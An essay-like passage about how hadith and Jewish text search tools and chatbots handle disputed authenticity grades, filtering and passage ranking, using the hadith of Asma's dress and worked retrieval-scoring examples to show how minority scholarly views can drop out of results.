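Al-Albani's critics accused him of replacing the works of great hadith scholars with his own judgements. Hamdeh lists the main replies. The longest, by Mahmud Mamduh, is a six-volume criticism of his division of the Sunan. Hasan al-Saqqaf collected cases in which al-Albani called a hadith sound in one place and weak in another. Habib al-Rahman al-A'zami criticized his errors and his being self-taught. A change of verdict isn't necessarily a fault, since a grader may find another chain later, but it matters when a database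 stores only one of the two verdicts. Even IslamWeb, a fatwa site that many Salafis read, says in *Sheikh al-Albani's classification of Hadith* (2003) that no scholar's grade is final unless the whole community agrees on it or so many people transmitted the report that it must be true.

According to SalafiRI, a Salafi website, the leading online hadith library sunnah.com took al-Albani's grades from Shamela, a free Arabic library. Sunnah.com's *About Us* page lists two sources of grades, al-Albani and "Darussalam". Darussalam is a publisher, and Zubair Ali Za'i, a Pakistani scholar who died in 2013, graded the hadiths in its editions. The page also says that the site hopes to add other graders, including Shu'ayb al-Arna'ut and Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda. Hamdeh counts Abu Ghudda among al-Albani's strongest critics, so adding his grades would make the site's grading more diverse.

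The same page gives the site's purpose as promoting a "mainstream and broadly accepted understanding" of the Prophet's example. Yet its most prominent grader is a man whom Hamdeh calls perhaps the most controversial scholar of the century. The second grader adds limited variety. SalafiRI places Darussalam's founder in the Ahl-i Hadith, a South Asian movement that, like the Salafis, rejects the duty to follow a school of law. A Hanafi who looks up the evidence for his school's way of praying will therefore see grades from two circles that oppose following a school. The most likely explanation is convenience, since both men had graded whole collections and their verdicts were already in books or files that a website could use.

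SalafiRI notes that sunnah.com's errors pass directly to the apps and websites that rely on it. In GTAF's *inquiry : classification of the ahadith*, a user of one of the developer's apps asked which scholars "Darussalam" referred to, and the reply directed him to sunnah.com. He had noticed that Darussalam called hadith 3095 in al-Tirmidhi's collection weak, and he believed that al-Tirmidhi himself had called it sound. In the usual printed text, however, al-Tirmidhi calls it gharib, meaning that he knew it through only one line of transmission, and adds that one of its transmitters was not well known. The user still made a good suggestion, which was that the app show at least what the collector had said about each hadith in his own book.

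Ansari, the assistant described earlier, also gives its language model a grade for each hadith its search tool returns, along with the collection and number. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), who describe the tool in *Ansari*, do not say whose grade it is. The model must admit uncertainty, but it can't do so about a disputed grade if it receives only one.

### What Asma was told to cover

One hadith in Abu Dawud's collection bears on whether a Muslim woman must cover her face in front of unrelated men. Asma, the sister of the Prophet's wife Aisha, came to him wearing thin clothes. He turned away and told her that once a woman reaches the age of menstruation, only "this and this" should be seen, and he pointed to his face and hands. If the report is sound, it is the most direct statement from the Prophet that a woman may leave both uncovered.

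Abu Dawud himself called the report mursal, using the word broadly, because Khalid ibn Durayk, who relates it from Aisha, never met her. Someone must have passed it from Aisha to Khalid, but nobody knows who.

Zubair Ali Za'i judged the chain weak for that reason and three others. *Hadith 4104*, a page on the website Tohed, prints his notes. A later collection by al-Bayhaqi has a chain that runs through the same four men, and HadithWeb ranks each of them in that collection's *Chapter on specifying looking at the face and hands due to necessity*.

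| Transmitter, from latest to earliest | Rank on HadithWeb | Za'i's objection |
|---|---|---|
| al-Walid ibn Muslim | Trustworthy | Reports it only with "from" |
| Sa'id ibn Bashir | Weak | Weak, and related unacceptable reports from Qatada |
| Qatada | Trustworthy, but known for tadlis | Reports it only with "from" |
| Khalid ibn Durayk | Trustworthy, but leaves out links | Did not hear it from Aisha |

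A program that only looked up each man's rank would find one weak transmitter and three trustworthy ones. It would miss the objection to al-Walid, which concerns how he reported this hadith, not his general honesty.

Al-Albani accepted that the chain was weak but graded the report sound because he thought other evidence supported it. He pointed to a version in which Qatada quotes the Prophet directly, and to a similar story from another woman, Asma bint Umays. That story comes through Ibn Lahi'a, an Egyptian judge whose memory many critics distrusted. He also cited the Companions' statements about the "visible" adornment that the Qur'an lets women show. Al-Bayhaqi had argued similarly in the eleventh century that the Companions' views made this position strong even though the report was mursal.

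The argument's weak point is that these chains may not be independent. Qatada is in the original chain and is also the source of the first supporting version. The tenth-century critic Ibn Adi knew of only one person, Sa'id ibn Bashir, who related the report from Qatada through Khalid, and he noted that Sa'id once named a different wife of the Prophet as its source. Perhaps Qatada always quoted the Prophet directly, and Sa'id added the names of Khalid and Aisha by mistake. If so, the first two chains are one, and the argument depends much more on the story of Asma bint Umays, whose chain is also weak. Judging by the chains alone, the critics seem to have the better case. Al-Albani's case is stronger if the Companions' opinions count as support, but the Companions could have held those opinions about women's dress even if this conversation never took place.

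Za'i therefore graded this chain, while al-Albani graded the report together with everything he thought confirmed it. Parallel Quran's *Sunan Abi Dawud* puts "Sahih, Daif" beside the report and describes each grade as one scholar's assessment of the chain. This description is misleading for al-Albani's grade, since he agreed that the chain had a gap.

A woman who searches for this report may see very different things:

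| What the tool does | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Shows only al-Albani's grade | The report, labelled sound |
| Shows only Za'i's grade | The report, labelled weak |
| Keeps only what al-Albani called sound | The report, with no sign of a dispute |
| Keeps only what Za'i called sound | Nothing |
| Shows both grades without names | The report, labelled both sound and weak |
| Searches only al-Bukhari and Muslim | Nothing, because neither of them included it |

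Sunnah.com's page for the report, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4104*, shows a single grade, "Sahih (Al-Albani)". It omits Za'i's verdict, although the site uses his grades elsewhere. In *Where does sunnah.com get its English Hadith sources?*, a blogger known as kentoseth found that the site used Darussalam's translation for all but two collections. Abu Dawud's was one of the two, which may explain the omission. The page does print Abu Dawud's remark about the missing transmitter, so a careful reader will see "Sahih" just below a statement that the chain is broken. A chatbot that receives only the Prophet's words and the grade would not have that warning.

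The grade alone does not settle the ruling. Tohed prints a commentary by Umar Farooq Saeedi, who denies that the report allows a woman to uncover her face. He cites the weak chain and also argues that the Prophet may have said this before the rules on veiling were revealed, a point that someone who accepts the report as sound could make too. Many jurists who allow an uncovered face rely mainly on the Qur'an's exception for what is visible, and would hold this view without the report. But the reader of a surfacing tool does not have a jurist's other arguments in mind, and a filter based on Za'i's grades would remove the plainest text for allowing an uncovered face.

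Al-Albani also had a position to defend. He wrote a book arguing that the face veil is optional, and Hamdeh notes that the book caused controversy in Saudi Arabia, where most women covered their faces. This doesn't prove that his conclusion influenced the grade, but the people who grade the evidence on disputed questions have often taken a side.

### How often graders disagree

One contested report shows that a different grader can change a hadith's grade, but not how often this happens. There seems to be no published rate of disagreement between al-Albani and Za'i, though their verdicts are online and sunnah.com offers grading data to developers. Al-Albani suggested a similar measure for beginners. Asked when someone is competent to grade hadith, he said in an answer on The Albaani Site that the person should compare his results with earlier scholars' written verdicts and see whether they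 agree in most cases.

A researcher would first have to decide what counts as a disagreement. If one scholar calls a report sahih and another calls it hasan, a filter that accepts both grades treats it the same way. What matters here is how often one scholar accepts a report and the other rejects it:

disagreement rate = reports that only one grader accepts ÷ all reports that both have graded

Suppose two graders judge the same 1,000 reports. Both accept 750 and both reject 130, while only the first accepts another 80 and only the second accepts the remaining 40. They disagree about 120 reports, which is 12% of the total but nearly half of the 250 that at least one of them rejects. A builder who reads that the graders "agree 88% of the time" could easily underestimate how much a filter's results depend on the choice of grader.

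The average could also hide large differences between subjects. People have little reason to dispute a report that recommends kindness to neighbours, but when schools disagree about how to pray or what women should wear, each has a motive to look for faults in the other's evidence. A useful study would measure disagreement separately for each disputed question. It would also need to check the labels against the printed books, because websites copy one another's mistakes.

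### Weak reports about good deeds

Scholars who agree that a report is weak can still disagree about whether to use it. Most Sunni scholars allowed weak reports for some purposes. In *Even If It's Not True It's True*, which traces this history from the ninth century to the present, Brown calls Sunni Islam "at heart a cult of authenticity" and finds it surprising that the mainstream nevertheless accepted unreliable hadith as evidence on subjects outside the core areas of law. A stricter minority always objected, and its view has spread in recent centuries. Both Salafis and Islamic modernists now commonly call for an end to the use of weak hadith. Hamdeh writes that al-Albani rejected weak hadith in every area, including the virtues of good deeds, where most Sunni scholars were lenient.

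Supporters of the lenient view argue that it carries little risk. According to Central Mosque's *Weak Ahadeeth,Fadhail (Virtues) & Fazail e Amaal*, if other evidence already shows that a deed is good, a report that may be true can encourage people to do it, and does no harm if false. The page quotes Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the ninth-century founder of the Hanbali school, as saying that he and his colleagues were "relaxed" about the chains of transmission for reports that encourage good or discourage evil.

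Muslims still widely read *Riyad al-Salihin*, a devotional collection by the thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi. Al-Albānī (1998), for example, lists the reports in it that he considered weak in *Ḍaʿīf Aḥādīth in al-Nawawī’s Riyāḍ al-Ṣāliḥīn (Gardens of the Righteous)*. The first entry includes the advice that "every ordeal is followed by easy circumstances". The Qur'an also promises ease with hardship, so a lenient scholar would see little danger in repeating the report. A strict scholar would reply that the Qur'an is enough, and that nobody should attribute words to the Prophet without good evidence that he said them.

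The strict side also denies that encouragement can be separated from law. "Recommended" is a legal category in Islamic law, so a scholar who recommends a special prayer on a special night because of a weak report has based a legal ruling on that report. A report that promises an enormous reward for a small act may also lead people to neglect harder duties. Brown notes that opponents thought unreliable hadith endangered social morality and violated Islam's own standards.

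Both sides cite early authorities. Living Islam lists hadith masters who accepted weak reports about good deeds, and says that Ahmad, Abu Dawud and the whole Hanafi school sometimes used weak reports in law too. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Taymiyya argued that scholars in Ahmad's time generally divided hadith only into sound and weak, so a report that Ahmad called weak might be one that later scholars would call hasan. If so, some of the old statements in favour of "weak" hadith don't apply to what a modern database labels da'if. But this argument doesn't account for later scholars such as al-Nawawi, who knew the category of hasan and still allowed weak reports for good deeds.

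IslamQA's *Our attitude concerning da'eef (weak) ahaadeeth which speak of good deeds* acknowledges the disagreement and gives the conditions that Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century authority, set for using a weak report. The report must not be very weak. The deed must fall under a principle that sound evidence supports. The person who acts on the report must not believe that the Prophet definitely said it, and should act only as a precaution. To meet the last condition, the reader has to know that the report is weak, so the mainstream view supports labeling weak reports as much as including them. The rabbis in Eduyot similarly wanted people to know which opinions the majority had rejected.

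A "sound only" filter applies the strict view to every user without showing them that there is a dispute. At the end of a day's fast, many Muslims say a short prayer that begins "O God, for You I have fasted". Abu Dawud's collection has it in a mursal report that al-Albani graded weak. The report just before it, which he graded hasan, has a different prayer. Someone who asks a filtered tool what the Prophet said on breaking his fast would see only the second prayer, and might conclude that her family had been saying the wrong one. Under the lenient rule she could use either, and an unfiltered tool that labels each report with its grade would let her see why people differ.

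Twelver scholars have a similar dispute. According to some of their reports, anyone who hears that a good deed brings a reward, and does it hoping for that reward, will receive it even if the Prophet never said so. Many jurists concluded from this that weak evidence is enough to recommend an act. Others, including the influential twentieth-century jurist al-Khoei, thought it meant only that the person would be rewarded, not that the act was recommended.

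### Chatbots limited to two collections

A builder can avoid choosing a grader by using only the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim. DeenPAL, a chatbot that answers questions about Islam from hadith, does this. Its documentation presents the restriction as a way to ground every answer in authentic sources, and its example question begins "What does Islam say". The program retrieves ten passages and gives four to the language model.

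A tool limited to Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim uses the two hadith collections that Sunni scholars rank highest. But by his own account, as later scholars relate it, al-Bukhari left out many sound hadith to keep his book from growing too long, so a report's absence from it is not evidence that the report is weak. The limit also excludes the four Sunan, which are organised largely around legal questions, so a user who asks about a point of practice may get only an indirect answer or none.

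The debate over the face veil shows what "indirect" can mean. Both collections tell of a woman who questioned the Prophet during a pilgrimage while his cousin al-Fadl stared at her because she was beautiful. The Prophet turned al-Fadl's face away. Jurists who allow an uncovered face argue that her face must have been visible and that the Prophet did not tell her to cover it. Their opponents answer that women do not wear a face veil while in the sacred state of pilgrimage. Al-Bukhari also reports Aisha's memory that women responded to the Qur'anic command to draw their veils over their chests by tearing up cloth and covering themselves with it. Some commentators take this to include their faces. Aisha's report is about clothing, so a semantic search for "what must a woman cover" will probably find it more easily than the story about al-Fadl. The tool could then favour the stricter view, although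 both reports are equally sound by its standard.

The limit can also discourage readers from questioning what they find. Chande, in *A Critical Evaluation*, observes that in a number of Muslim circles, people end discussion of a puzzling hadith by saying that it appears in al-Bukhari or Muslim. He thinks that al-Bukhari's method was sound but did not remove every unreliable report. Al-Albani, Sunnah.com's main grader, called some of Muslim's hadith weak, and Mamduh wrote a book against him for it. The site describes its grades as covering hadith outside these two collections, so a visitor would not learn about those judgments from them.

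### A Christian comparison: the ending of Mark

Christian publishers face a similar choice with the last twelve verses of the Gospel of Mark. In the two oldest complete copies of the chapter, both from the fourth century, the book ends when women find Jesus' tomb empty and run away afraid. Most later manuscripts continue with his appearances to the disciples. Most scholars think another writer added these verses, partly because their style is different. The addition is old, though, since Irenaeus, a bishop in Gaul, quoted one of the verses as Mark's in about 180.

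In these verses, Jesus promises that believers will pick up snakes and will not be harmed by poison, and a few Appalachian churches handle venomous snakes in worship because of this promise. A tool that searched only what scholars think Mark wrote would leave out the main text for the practice.

Most modern Bibles print the longer ending of Mark in brackets or with a note about the manuscripts, so readers can decide what to make of it. The note doesn't settle whether the verses are scripture, because a text can be scripture even if its traditional author did not write it. The Catholic Church, for example, accepts them as canonical. With hadith, authenticity and authority are harder to separate, because a report's authority rests on the claim that it records what the Prophet said, did or approved. Even so, the lenient scholars allowed Muslims to act on some reports without being sure of that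 claim.

### Four ways to use a grade

Filtering is the easiest approach to build and gives the strongest protection against fabricated reports. Almost nobody defends showing those as the Prophet's words, so a tool loses little by removing reports that graders from different camps agree are fabricated. Filtering out weak reports is much harder to justify in a general tool, because its developers have to choose which grader to follow and decide whether weak hadith may be used. They also have to account for missing grades. A program that keeps only records with the word "sahih" may drop al-Bukhari's collection because nobody thought its hadith needed a label.

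Down-ranking keeps weak reports in the corpus but moves them lower in the results. A program might multiply each similarity score by a weight for the grade:

adjusted score = similarity × grade weight

Suppose the weight is 1 for sound reports and 0.9 for weak ones, and the report of Asma has a similarity score of 0.84. It keeps that score under al-Albani's grade and falls to about 0.76 under Za'i's. If the tool shows four passages and the fourth scores 0.78, the lower score drops the report from the results, just as a filter would. Similarity scores are often close together, so even a mild penalty can have this effect. A reader is less likely to notice this than an open filter, because the builder can truthfully say that nothing was excluded.

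When a tool labels a report with its grade and the grader's name, readers can still see the report and know whose opinion the grade is. Sunnah.com asks AI tools that cite its grades to name the grader. The name helps readers who know that al-Albani was a Salafi or that Za'i was strict about corroboration, but to a newcomer it may only make the grade look more official. Even with the grader named, the page for Asma's report shows only one grade, "Sahih (Al-Albani)".

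Parallel Quran goes furthest, aiming to show every assessment it has "rather than pick a winner". This is the fairest option where graders disagree, but a list of names can mislead too. If five graders all copied one earlier critic, a reader may count them as five independent opinions. The list also depends on who has graded whole collections in a form that a website can import, which favours prolific modern scholars over jurists who discussed a report only when they needed it for an argument.

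A tool that serves Muslims of different schools should probably filter out only reports that scholars agree are fabricated, rank passages without using grades, and show each verdict with the grader's name and reason. For Asma's report, that could take three lines: Abu Dawud noted a missing link between Khalid and Aisha, Za'i rejected the chain for this and other faults, and al-Albani accepted the report because of supporting evidence. A tool for a single school could reasonably use that school's graders. Users who want only sound reports could still turn on a filter, as long as they choose the grader and the tool shows how many passages it has hidden.

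## Ranking the texts and choosing how many to show

Even after a builder decides which reports to keep, a tool usually has far more passages than it can show. Abu Ahmad, Ballout and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Tafsir at QIAS 2025 Shared Task*, describe an Arabic system they built for a competition in answering questions about Islam. Keyword matching first finds 1,000 candidate passages, embeddings then reduce these to 200, and a slower model chooses five to give the language model. For questions about inheritance, the system searches 32,000 fatwas from IslamWeb, so the language model receives about one in 6,400.

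Ranking in steps saves money. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, explains in *Ranking and reranking* that cheap, fast methods run first so that the expensive model only has to reorder a short list. But each step receives only the passages that the previous step kept. Embeddings come second in this system, so they can't recover a passage that the keyword step missed, however close its meaning is to the question.

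### Turning the question into a search

When a language model turns the question into search queries, its choice of terms can favour one side of a dispute before any scoring starts. Suppose a shopper asks whether to buy Israeli vegetables in the sabbatical year. The model could search for *heter mechirah*, the usual name for the sale of the land to a non-Jew, and find writers arguing for and against it. Or it could search for *sefichin*, crops that sprouted on their own that year, which the early rabbis forbade people to eat. Both searches are sensible, but the second will mostly return prohibitions, many much older than the dispute about the sale.

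Sefaria says its Library Assistant can also tailor its response to the text a reader has open. This is useful to someone who asks what a difficult line means. But two people who type the same question may get different sources because one of them was reading an opponent of the sale.

### Keyword scores

The keyword step uses BM25, which is also Elasticsearch's default formula. For each word in the query, BM25 calculates:

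word score = rarity × (k₁ + 1) × f ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length in the corpus. The passage's score is the sum of its word scores. Abu Ahmad and colleagues set k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75, which are common choices. The k₁ setting limits how much repetition can raise a word's score, so the score always stays below 2.2 times the word's rarity. The b setting controls how heavily the formula penalises long passages.

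A common formula for rarity is:

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, a word that appears in 100 of them has a rarity of 6.9, and a word that appears in 10,000 has a rarity of 2.3. A passage's score therefore rises most when it shares a rare word with the question.

Ranking by keyword favors texts that use the questioner's vocabulary. Classical jurists often permit something by writing that there is "no harm in it". If someone asks whether horse meat is forbidden, a passage that calls it forbidden matches that word, while a passage that permits it with "no harm in it" doesn't. The prohibition is therefore likely to rank higher, even though the person asked an open question.

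BM25 also favours short passages. A passage of half the average length that uses a word once scores 1.26 times the word's rarity weight. A passage of twice the average length that uses it once scores 0.71 times that weight, and would have to use the word three times to overtake the shorter one. A manual that states a ruling in one line therefore has an advantage over a long discussion that names the subject once and then works through the objections. Engineers can reduce this advantage by cutting the books into passages of similar length, but a cut may separate a ruling from the dissent that follows it.

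The system removes stopwords, which are very common words such as "of" and "the", before it calculates the keyword scores. Arabic stopword lists often include words for "not". If this system's list includes them, a sentence that permits eating horse meat could get the same score as that sentence with "not" added. The keyword scores then couldn't be used to distinguish the two sides, though they wouldn't favour either one.

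In *Introducing ChavrutAI's Search*, Brand describes a tool that uses Sefaria's search engine to search the Talmud and the Hebrew Bible. He warns that a search for one form of a Hebrew verb may not find the others. His early results also included a German translation of the Talmud that Sefaria's index had labelled as English, so he limited the English results to one translation of the Talmud and one of the Bible. The English results now depend on those translators' choice of words, so a search for "lulav", the name for the palm branch used at the festival of Sukkot, won't find a verse where the translator wrote "branches of palm trees".

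### Embeddings and the reranker

The next step compares the embedding of the question with those of the 1,000 candidates and keeps the 200 most similar. This favors passages worded like the question. Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that people ask in Modern Standard Arabic, while the older sources are in Classical Arabic. A recent fatwa that restates the question in today's language may therefore score higher than a medieval manual, regardless of which one permits the practice. Texts from question-and-answer websites have an especially large advantage because each begins with a question much like the user's. If one school has answered far more questions online than another, the ranking will favor that school.

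Embedding models also tend to do better with short passages on a single point. They represent each passage as one list of numbers, and a sentence about horse meat in a long chapter on food has little influence on that list. Texts in languages the models handle less well are also at a disadvantage, because a poor representation of a text is less likely to resemble a question about it.

The last model is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate, since the model can, for example, distinguish a passage about donkeys from one about horses. This system's cross-encoder was trained to score relevance on MMARCO, a machine-translated collection of ordinary web searches, where good results tend to answer the question directly. So it may well score a confident ruling higher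 than a passage that sets out three opinions and leaves the matter open. Many cross-encoders also process only the first few hundred words of a text. For inheritance questions, the system treats each fatwa as one passage, so a dissenting view near the end of a long fatwa might not affect the fatwa's score.

On a test of general Islamic knowledge, retrieval raised the accuracy of Fanar, a language model designed for Arabic and Islamic content, from 55% to 80%, and that of Mistral, a general-purpose model, from 69% to 79%. It helped less with inheritance questions, where Fanar rose from 44% to 45% and Mistral from 35% to 39%, probably because those questions depend more on calculation than on texts. But the questions were multiple-choice with one correct answer. A system could get full marks after retrieving five passages from the same school, so the test doesn't measure whether it finds both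 sides of a dispute. Abu Ahmad and colleagues did find errors where the passages were relevant but incomplete.

### What a small advantage does to the top five

Suppose that 100 passages are equally relevant to a question and 20 of them support the minority view. If the program draws five at random, the chance that none of them supports the minority is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

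So about one page in three shows only the majority view, even though nothing in the program favours it. With ten places the chance falls to about 10%, and with 20 it is below 1%.

Real programs rank passages by score, and the two sides may not score equally well. Suppose the similarity scores on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the majority's passages score slightly higher on average because they are shorter or read more like the question. The chance of seeing no minority passage rises quickly:

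| Majority's average advantage in score | No minority passage in the top five | No minority passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 39% |
| 0.02 | 89% | 73% |

An advantage of 0.01 is tiny compared with the gap in the earlier *Odyssey* example, where the sentence about pizza scored at least 0.12 below the matching verse. Yet it doubles the chance that the minority view disappears from the top five, and a top ten with that advantage leaves that view out more often than a random top five does.

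This happens because the program shows only the highest-scoring passages. Most of the minority's passages score higher than many of the majority's, but that doesn't affect which five the reader sees. A builder who compared the two sides' average scores could easily conclude that the difference was too small to matter.

The numbers are invented, and a real corpus would be more complicated. For instance, passages that quote one another have similar scores, so a whole group of them may appear on the page or be left off together. The ranking can also favor the minority if its texts are short and modern and the majority's are long and old.

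### Links and study sheets in Sefaria's search

A program can also rank a text by its popularity. Sefaria's ordinary search engine, which readers can use without the chatbot, seems to do this. According to its developer page *Search*, the default method multiplies a passage's text-matching score by a value named "pagesheetrank", which comes from a "Sheet Rank algorithm" that the page doesn't define. Judging by its name, the value probably combines links between texts with how often people put a passage in their source sheets, the collections of texts that Sefaria's users make for classes and study groups.

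The link half of the name presumably refers to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A page ranks higher if many pages link to it, and a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. Sefaria's *Top 10 Sources by PageRank* (2017) reports an experiment that applied this method to the library's links. Of the eleven passages on the list, eight are verses of law from the Torah, two are from the Mishnah and the other is Genesis 1:1. The top two are verses about the palm branches of Sukkot and about divorce. Sefaria's explanation is that later writers often quote legal verses to work out the law.

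Moving such verses up the page doesn't obviously favour a side, since both sides of a legal dispute usually quote the same verse. Popularity matters more when two later authorities disagree. Suppose a little-known rabbi's reply scores 10 for how well it matches the query and has a popularity value of 1, while a famous reply scores 7 and has a popularity value of 1.5. Multiplying gives 10 for the little-known reply and 10.5 for the famous one, so the famous one ranks first. If popularity also includes use in source sheets, teachers will find the famous reply first and put it in more sheets, which will raise its value again.

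How a program combines popularity with text matching can matter as much as whether it uses popularity at all. Elastic's *Incorporating static relevance signals into the score* gives an example that adds PageRank ÷ (10 + PageRank) to the BM25 score. This adds at most one point, so it will mostly separate passages that were already close. Other formulas can give popularity much more weight. Open Library, a catalogue of ordinary books, switched from adding popularity to multiplying by it because popular titles were getting too much weight. In Open Library's *Improving Search by 10%* (2026), a test search for Bill Clinton's *My Life* ranked the book 19th after the change, up from 101st. The update also altered how the search engine scores matching words and phrases, so popularity may not explain the whole jump. The collection hadn't changed, but before the update, a reader who looked only at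 the first page or two would have thought the library didn't have the book.

Sefaria has also used popularity to rank texts on its topic pages. An earlier Sefaria help page defined "relevance" there as the number of times other texts mention a source, which put the Hebrew Bible above its commentaries. Readers could choose chronological order instead. Sefaria's *How to Sort Search Results* says that topic pages no longer allow sorting, although readers can still sort ordinary search results by relevance or date. For users' source sheets, Sefaria's *How we use AI to rank relevance of user-created Sheets* says that language models rate how relevant each sheet is to the passage on screen. Readers can also sort the sheets by views or date. Ranking by content gives a new sheet a better chance than ranking by views would, but the order depends on the model's ratings.

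It isn't clear how much of this applies to the Library Assistant. It has a keyword search tool, but Sefaria's description of the assistant doesn't explain how any of its tools order their results.

### An agent's choice of book

Ansari's language model chooses which collection to search, and this choice ranks texts before any formula scores them. Kadous and colleagues report how often the model used each tool in a sample of 22,081 conversation threads:

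| Tool | Share of threads |
|---|---|
| Qur'an | 51.6% |
| Hadith | 43.8% |
| Encyclopedia of fiqh | 34.1% |
| Tafsir | 3.2% |

A thread can use more than one of the four tools. The shares add up to 132.7%, so the average thread used about 1.3 of them. The model searched the Qur'an far more often than scholars' commentaries on it. About 16 threads included a Qur'an search for every one that included a commentary search.

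On legal questions, the encyclopedia is most useful for showing disagreement, because it sets out the Sunni schools' positions side by side. If the model stops after the Qur'an and hadith, the reader may see one report and never learn that three schools understand it differently. Going straight to scripture is also a position within Islam. Salafis recommend it, while a traditional Hanafi expects a layman to start from the school's jurists' interpretations of the texts. So the order in which the model searches these sources can bring the tool closer to one of these groups, even if every search returns balanced results.

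The figures don't show how often this happens. Many threads without an encyclopedia search probably didn't need one, such as requests for a comforting verse or help with a sermon. A more useful number would be the share of disputed legal questions for which the model never searched the encyclopedia. The pattern may change when the developers replace the underlying model, as they have done several times, since a new model could tend to use different tools.

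The developers limit the model to ten tool calls per question and three consecutive uses of the same tool, after which it has to try something else or write its answer. They have less control over how texts are scored within each collection, because Ansari's tools send the query to outside search services. The ranking an Ansari user gets therefore depends on the language model, the search services and the people who wrote the model's instructions.

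Those instructions describe Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition. They tell it to present the main positions objectively, emphasise consensus and avoid promoting minority opinions as mainstream. The last rule resembles the rabbis' wish for people to know when an opinion is a minority one. But the model may have little besides the retrieved passages to show it what the majority thinks. If a small scoring advantage has filled all five places with one view, the instruction to emphasise consensus could lead the model to report a consensus that doesn't exist.

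### Ways to keep the minority on the page

The simplest remedy is to keep more passages (a larger k). Abu Ahmad and colleagues kept five because the language models they used could take only a limited amount of text. That limit matters less now. A typical Ansari conversation involves about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and costs roughly ten US cents, so a builder could give the model 50 short passages without much trouble. Keeping more passages doesn't require anyone to decide which positions count, so it avoids most of the arguments about neutrality. But somebody still has to shorten the list, because few readers will go through 50 passages, and a model that summarises them makes a new selection. Language models also tend to make better use of passages near the beginning or end of a long input, so the 27th may have little influence on the answer.

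The effect of randomizing depends on where the program does it. Shuffling the final five passages keeps the same one from always coming first, which matters because readers respond to order, but it can't restore a passage that didn't make the five. Drawing five at random from everything above a minimum score removes small scoring advantages among those passages. In the example, each page would then miss the minority view 32% of the time, and someone who searches twice would miss it both times only about 10% of the time. Because the draw gives every passage an equal chance, a school with many books keeps its advantage. The method also depends on the minimum score being fair to both sides.

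Diversity reranking looks more promising, since it tries to choose passages that differ from one another. A standard version, maximal marginal relevance, picks the best passage first and then gives each remaining candidate this score:

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

The builder chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on variety. But embeddings mostly measure what a text is about. Suppose the program has chosen a passage that forbids using the dairy spoon, and λ is 0.7. One candidate permits the spoon in almost the same words, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to the chosen passage of 0.95. Another explains how to clean meat pots, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70. The first scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31, and the second scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.35. The program picks the cleaning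 instructions and leaves out the opposing ruling because it is too similar to the passage already chosen. Diversity reranking can therefore make this problem worse, and a builder who turned it on to be fair might not notice.

Sefaria has diversified sources more deliberately on about 1,000 topic pages. Leibowitz (2024) explains in *Linear Programming, Topic Curation, and API Tips (December 2024, Issue 3)* that his team scored sources for relevance and for how much their ideas differed. The team then used integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of rules, to include as many of the library's categories as possible. They took inspiration from an instruction in the Talmud to divide one's study equally among the Hebrew Bible, the Mishnah and the Talmud.

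This is a good way to introduce a topic, and its standard of fairness comes from the tradition itself. But the categories are kinds of book. A page on the sabbatical year could include a verse, a paragraph of Mishnah, a page of Talmud and a modern responsum, and only the responsum might mention the sale of the land. The page would cover four categories but only one side of the modern dispute. The same program could maximise the number of positions instead, if someone first labelled each source with the position it takes.

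A quota per school also needs labels. In the example with 100 passages, reserving one of the five places for the minority ensures that it always appears. For Islamic law, a builder could search each school's books separately and take the best passage from each. This also removes much of the advantage from wording and length, since Hanafi passages are ranked only against other Hanafi passages.

The builder then has to choose which schools get a place. If there are five places and each of the four Sunni schools gets one, the fifth could go to the Twelvers, the Zaydis or the Ibadis, or to whichever Sunni school discusses the question most. Quotas by school can also miss a disagreement inside a school, such as the Hanafi one about horse meat, because a single Hanafi passage may give only one side. Where the schools agree, the page would give the same ruling four times and might leave no room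 for the reasons behind it. If a school never discussed the question, the program should leave its place empty and tell the reader why, because the nearest match may be about something else.

A builder could instead have a language model sort the top 200 passages by their conclusion and take some from each group. This handles disagreements within a school and doesn't need labels in advance, but the positions then depend on how the model groups the passages. A ruling that permits the vegetables only for the poor, or only when nothing else is available, could end up under "permits", under "forbids" or in a group of its own, and its placement would change how many places each side gets. A scholar can check these groupings for twenty well-known disputes but not for every question users type.

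For a tool that serves several schools, separate searches by school seem the best starting point on legal questions, with the model's sorting used to check for disagreements within a school. The builder still has to choose which schools to include, but can publish that choice as a list, so users can see whether their school is missing. They would be unlikely to notice if a single search ranked another school's texts above their own because of a 0.01 difference in similarity score.

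## Choosing commentaries and translations

The Torah has no rule about dairy spoons. The law behind the spoon question comes from a sentence that appears three times in it and forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk. If a tool answered with that sentence alone, a reader who took it literally would conclude that the spoon was fine. In the Talmud, the rabbis read the three appearances as separate bans on cooking meat with milk, eating the mixture and benefiting from it, and later rabbis worked out what follows for pots and utensils. Many Karaites, who reject the Talmud's authority, read the sentence more narrowly. The verse is authentic and relevant, but showing it alone leads the reader towards a Karaite's conclusion rather than a rabbi's.

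### Who may read a verse without help

Religious communities disagree about how much help an ordinary believer needs. The Westminster Confession, a Protestant statement of 1646, says that even the unlearned can understand from scripture what they need for salvation, though some passages are hard. A century earlier, the Council of Trent had forbidden Catholics to interpret scripture in ways that contradict the Church's understanding. Most Twelver Shia, like traditional Hanafis, rely on jurists, usually following one senior jurist on practical questions. Sefaria begins its page about AI with a passage from the Mishnah in which Moses passes the Torah to Joshua, Joshua to the elders, and so on down a chain of teachers.

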